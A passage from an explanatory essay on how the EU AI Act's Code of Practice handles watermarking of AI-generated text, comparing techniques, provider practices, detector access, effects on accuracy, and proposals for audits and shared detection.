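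Stronger marks do better on these tests, but the Code sets no minimum detection rate, so the 99% that Rieff and colleagues aimed for is not a legal requirement. A provider that accepts weaker detection to avoid damaging the text can argue that nothing better is technically feasible, although that argument gets harder to make as detectors improve.

In practice, the Code requires signatories to mark long passages of plain text through the choice of words. Its drafters define a watermark as something tied to the content that a detector can recover after changes. Hidden characters would vanish when someone retyped the text, so little besides the wording can carry the mark. Signatories may use a different technique if they can prove to the authorities that it works at least as well. A company that doesn't sign can choose its own means of compliance, but the European Commission warns that it may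 face more requests for information.

### Alternatives that leave the words alone

Signed metadata has no effect on what a model writes. Under the C2PA standard, software attaches a cryptographically signed note to a file, recording that an AI system made or processed it. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, the law professor Edwards (2026) prefers this method for images but explains that it fails for text because anyone who copies a paragraph into an email or a plain text editor leaves the metadata behind.

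Provider logs don't change the words either, and a provider can store condensed fingerprints instead of whole outputs. Logs would work even for a long program with almost no entropy, where a watermark has almost no token choices to influence. An earlier draft of the Code let providers rely on logs or fingerprints where neither metadata nor watermarks were reliable, and gave text as an example, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

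The final Code allows logs only as a supplement to a watermark, so for text its drafters chose a technique that can affect the wording over one that can't. They cite concerns about logging, including privacy, security, cost and the difficulty of storing so much text. Privacy was also Aaronson's objection to a searchable log.

A company that hasn't signed the Code could still argue that logging alone satisfies Article 50(2) of the Act, since the guidelines list logging among the possible techniques. The Code's drafters disagree, and only the Court of Justice could settle the question.

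The Code also permits software to add the watermark to a finished text, for example by having a model rewrite it. The provider can count the text's tokens before marking it, skip code and quotations, and compare the two versions before the user sees either. But rewriting takes extra computation, prevents users from seeing the answer as it is generated, and can introduce errors.

### Who marks text in December 2026

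By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the Code, according to the European Commission. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the part that covers marking.

Anthropic watermarks text from its newest models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and from several models it released before August. It applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit watermarking by region. Its warning that non-default temperature, top-p and top-k settings may make the watermark less reliable now applies only to Sonnet 4.6.

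Anthropic's detector is in private preview, and only certain groups can apply for access. These are regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups, and businesses that need to check their own Claude output.

Google has given conflicting answers about whether it marks text from the Gemini API. When the maker of a small game asked about this in the forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, someone replying on Google's behalf said that the text wasn't marked and that Google had no plans to mark it. The same person later corrected this, writing that all such text carries SynthID, including text from Google AI Studio.

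A later reply in the thread confirmed that outsiders have no public or self-service tool for checking this text. Google's detector portal accepts only images, video and audio. The open-source text detector works only for people who run a model themselves with their own keys.

This matters to the game maker because anyone who sells a product built on Gemini can have their own marking duty. The Commission lets them rely on Google's watermark, but only if a way to detect it is also available. They currently have to trust Google on both the watermark and the detection.

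OpenAI's marking in August focused on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Information Age reported that OpenAI planned to extend the marking to text but had not said how or when. OpenAI's watermark for text is textGrain, the method with an entropy budget. OpenAI also offers a public web page and an API that check content for its provenance signals, including C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks.

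Mistral has published Keyrings, and Meta's researchers designed TextSeal. Publishing a method doesn't show which of a company's products use it, whether customers can switch it off, or who can run the detector.

### Whether marked answers contain more falsehoods

Whether the duty to mark text conflicts with honesty or capability depends on the watermarking method, which the law lets the provider choose. Strong logit-biasing watermarks made models misreport facts from documents. A distribution-preserving watermark shouldn't cause such errors on average over keys, and the losses researchers measured with such methods probably came from the settings or software used.

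A provider can therefore meet the legal duty without making its model less truthful. It would have to compare marked and unmarked answers to factual questions under the key it uses to be confident of this, because a single key can make the same wrong word more likely in many conversations. The Code could require this comparison with little extra work for signatories, since they already have to test their detectors on a wide range of content.

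### Whether providers describe the mark accurately

Anthropic makes several promises about its watermark, and Nemecek and colleagues sort such promises by what it would take to check them. Some can be checked with public tools alone, some only with the provider's cooperation, and others only by auditors that don't yet exist. The table applies their approach to four of Anthropic's promises.

| Anthropic's promise | What outsiders can establish |
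|---|---|
| No hidden characters and no extra tokens | They can test this on Claude itself, and it holds |
| No practical effect on quality or content | They can test open models, but for Claude they need matched outputs with the mark on and off |
| Light editing probably won't remove the mark | Tests of open models agree, but Claude's detection threshold is unknown |
| No way to trace text to a person or organisation | Only an audit of the keys could confirm this |

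The promise about tracing is the hardest to check. The published SynthID-Text method puts no information about the user into the text. But if a provider gave every customer a different key, it could trace a text to a customer by finding the matching key. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test could distinguish this from a single shared key. They have no evidence that Anthropic does this, and Anthropic states that neither the watermark nor its key would reveal anything about users.

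Anthropic's promise about quality is reasonable for a single answer, provided that it uses two candidates per match. The promise is incomplete for repeated answers, which may become less varied, as Google's researchers concede in the supplement to their SynthID-Text article. Anthropic cites that article as evidence that quality is unchanged, but doesn't mention this limit in its announcement or help page. Google DeepMind's claim that creativity is unaffected also omits it.

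Not knowing about this limit doesn't harm a person who reads one letter from Claude, but it could mislead developers who treat agreement among repeated answers as a sign of confidence. How much the limit matters for Claude depends on settings Anthropic hasn't disclosed.

A provider could be more accurate in almost as few words by writing that the watermark doesn't change the average quality of a single answer but may make repeated answers to the same question more alike.

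### Whether users should know which version the provider tested

Companies publish benchmark scores and safety test results when they release a model. If they ran the tests without the watermark, the results describe a system that customers can't use.

A distribution-preserving watermark should not change scores on average when a test grades one answer per question, but it may when scores depend on several attempts, as in majority voting. Refusal rates can also depend on the key, so the results of a safety test run with one key may not hold for a model deployed with another.

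Users have a good claim to know whether the published scores were measured with the watermark on, because Claude's users can't remove it and the provider adds it mainly for the benefit of other people. A provider might reply that it often changes system prompts, default settings and serving software without announcing each change, but many developers can set their own prompt and temperature.

Nemecek and colleagues ask for more detail, including the strength of the mark and the share of each type of output that falls below any entropy cutoff. They argue that disclosing this wouldn't reveal the key or help anyone remove the mark, because successful attacks such as paraphrasing don't use the information. Their argument is mostly convincing, but the width of the window may be an exception, since a narrow window makes the scoring easier to work out. A provider could disclose the width only to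 auditors.

They also conclude that providers have chosen not to release matched outputs, since these would be easy to produce.

### What a detected mark reveals about origin

A watermark could make text more honest by revealing that a machine helped produce it. However, people could easily mistake the mark for evidence that the machine was the author.

Suppose a novelist writes a story in Danish and has Claude translate it into English. Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries as much of the watermark as a story Claude invented, and the detector can't distinguish the two. The guidelines don't require a mark on the translation. Axios gives a similar warning to press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own drafts.

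Proofreading is less of a problem. If Claude corrects 20 words in a 1,000-word text, the human author wrote the other 980, and the key had almost no influence on them. Anthropic expects that such corrections may be too few to register.

Edwards defends Anthropic's broad approach. The law exempts standard editing from the marking requirement but doesn't forbid marking it. Edwards treats the wrong conclusions people draw from a mark as a problem for social norms, and advises writers whose reputations couldn't survive a Claude watermark not to use Claude at all. This reading of the law is sound, but it offers little help to a translator's client who sees "AI detected" and concludes that AI wrote the text. The wording of the detector's result therefore matters, since "Claude wrote this text" would often be inaccurate when "Claude processed this text" would be correct.

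A missing mark is even weaker evidence, and a reader who takes it as proof of human authorship is worse off than one who ran no test. The text may be short or heavily edited, or it may come from a model that doesn't watermark its output.

False alarms also add up when a reader has to check a text with many companies' detectors. If ten providers each run a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate, and the errors are independent, a text that none of their models touched has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. One option is to put a public signpost in the content showing which detector to use, which would avoid most of these extra tests. In plain text, the signpost would probably have to be another pattern in the words, which could also affect the text's quality.

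A watermark also does not show whether a text is true. Edwards worries that platforms will start to treat the presence or absence of a watermark as evidence that content is deceptive or unlawful. According to a 2026 UK parliamentary briefing that Edwards cites, no major platform yet filters content this way.

### Whether provenance is worth a small cost

The Commission wants the law to reduce deception, impersonation, fraud and manipulation at scale. Readers who never use a chatbot bear much of that harm, which is an argument for asking chatbot users to accept a slight loss if the mark helps others.

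Large campaigns are also where a weak watermark works best. At the 39% detection rate that Nemecek and colleagues measured for 200-token passages, the detector provides poor evidence about any one passage. But if a network of fake accounts posted 100 unedited passages of that length, the detector would flag about 39 of them, compared with about one if they were unmarked. An investigator could be nearly certain that a marked model wrote many of the posts. A provider that wants to detect such campaigns doesn't need a watermark strong enough to damage individual answers.

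A watermark also has an advantage over classifiers that judge style, which flag non-native English writers unusually often because a limited vocabulary looks predictable. Nemecek and colleagues argue that this finding doesn't carry over directly to watermark detection, because the detector tests for the key's pattern. They caution that detection may still work unevenly across languages.

Critics reply that the people who cause the most harm can avoid the mark. A fraudster can use an unmarked open model to write the text or to rewrite marked text, while an ordinary user's letter stays marked. Edwards shares this doubt about labelling duties in general and compares them to failed attempts to make spammers label their emails. Gruber's objection, that the user gains nothing from the mark, is strongest for people who do not intend to deceive anyone.

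OpenAI raised similar concerns in 2024, when it explained why it had not released a text watermark it had built. Even a low false-alarm rate would produce many wrong accusations at scale, and the burden would fall more heavily on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI writing tools.

Nemecek and colleagues make a different argument against the present system. They think the measured loss in quality is small, and the system's real failure is that nobody outside the companies can check it. Article 50 requires marking and detection, but not an independent audit or a shared test. The provider sets the strength of the mark, calibrates the detector, decides who may use it and rules on disputes. If a detector wrongly flags someone, that person can challenge the result only through the company that produced it.

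They propose accredited audits of how providers manage their keys, a common evaluation protocol, and a shared way to submit a text to every provider's detector. These would add to the matched outputs and disclosed settings. The Act already allows the Commission to make common rules binding if it finds the Code inadequate.

Their criticism that the Code specifies no auditor, protocol or shared interface is slightly too harsh. Signatories must document their tests, give market surveillance authorities access to their marking and detection systems on a reasoned request, and meet the deadline for making detectors work together. But the criticism is right about the quality of the text, because none of these provisions covers it. Signatories also use their own tests until recognised benchmarks exist.

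Limited access to detectors weakens the case for marking text, especially as a way to help ordinary readers. Under the guidelines, marking is meant to help people distinguish AI-generated content from other content, and anyone who might encounter such content should have access to detection. But because an unreliable result could mislead the public, the Code lets signatories restrict detectors for free-form text to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and regulators.

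That restriction is sensible while detection is weak, and experts can still use the mark to expose a campaign or check a disputed document. But a reader who doubts a single article can't test it, even though the watermark affected the wording of every marked article. The Code treats the restriction as temporary, lasting only until more reliable detectors for plain text become standard.
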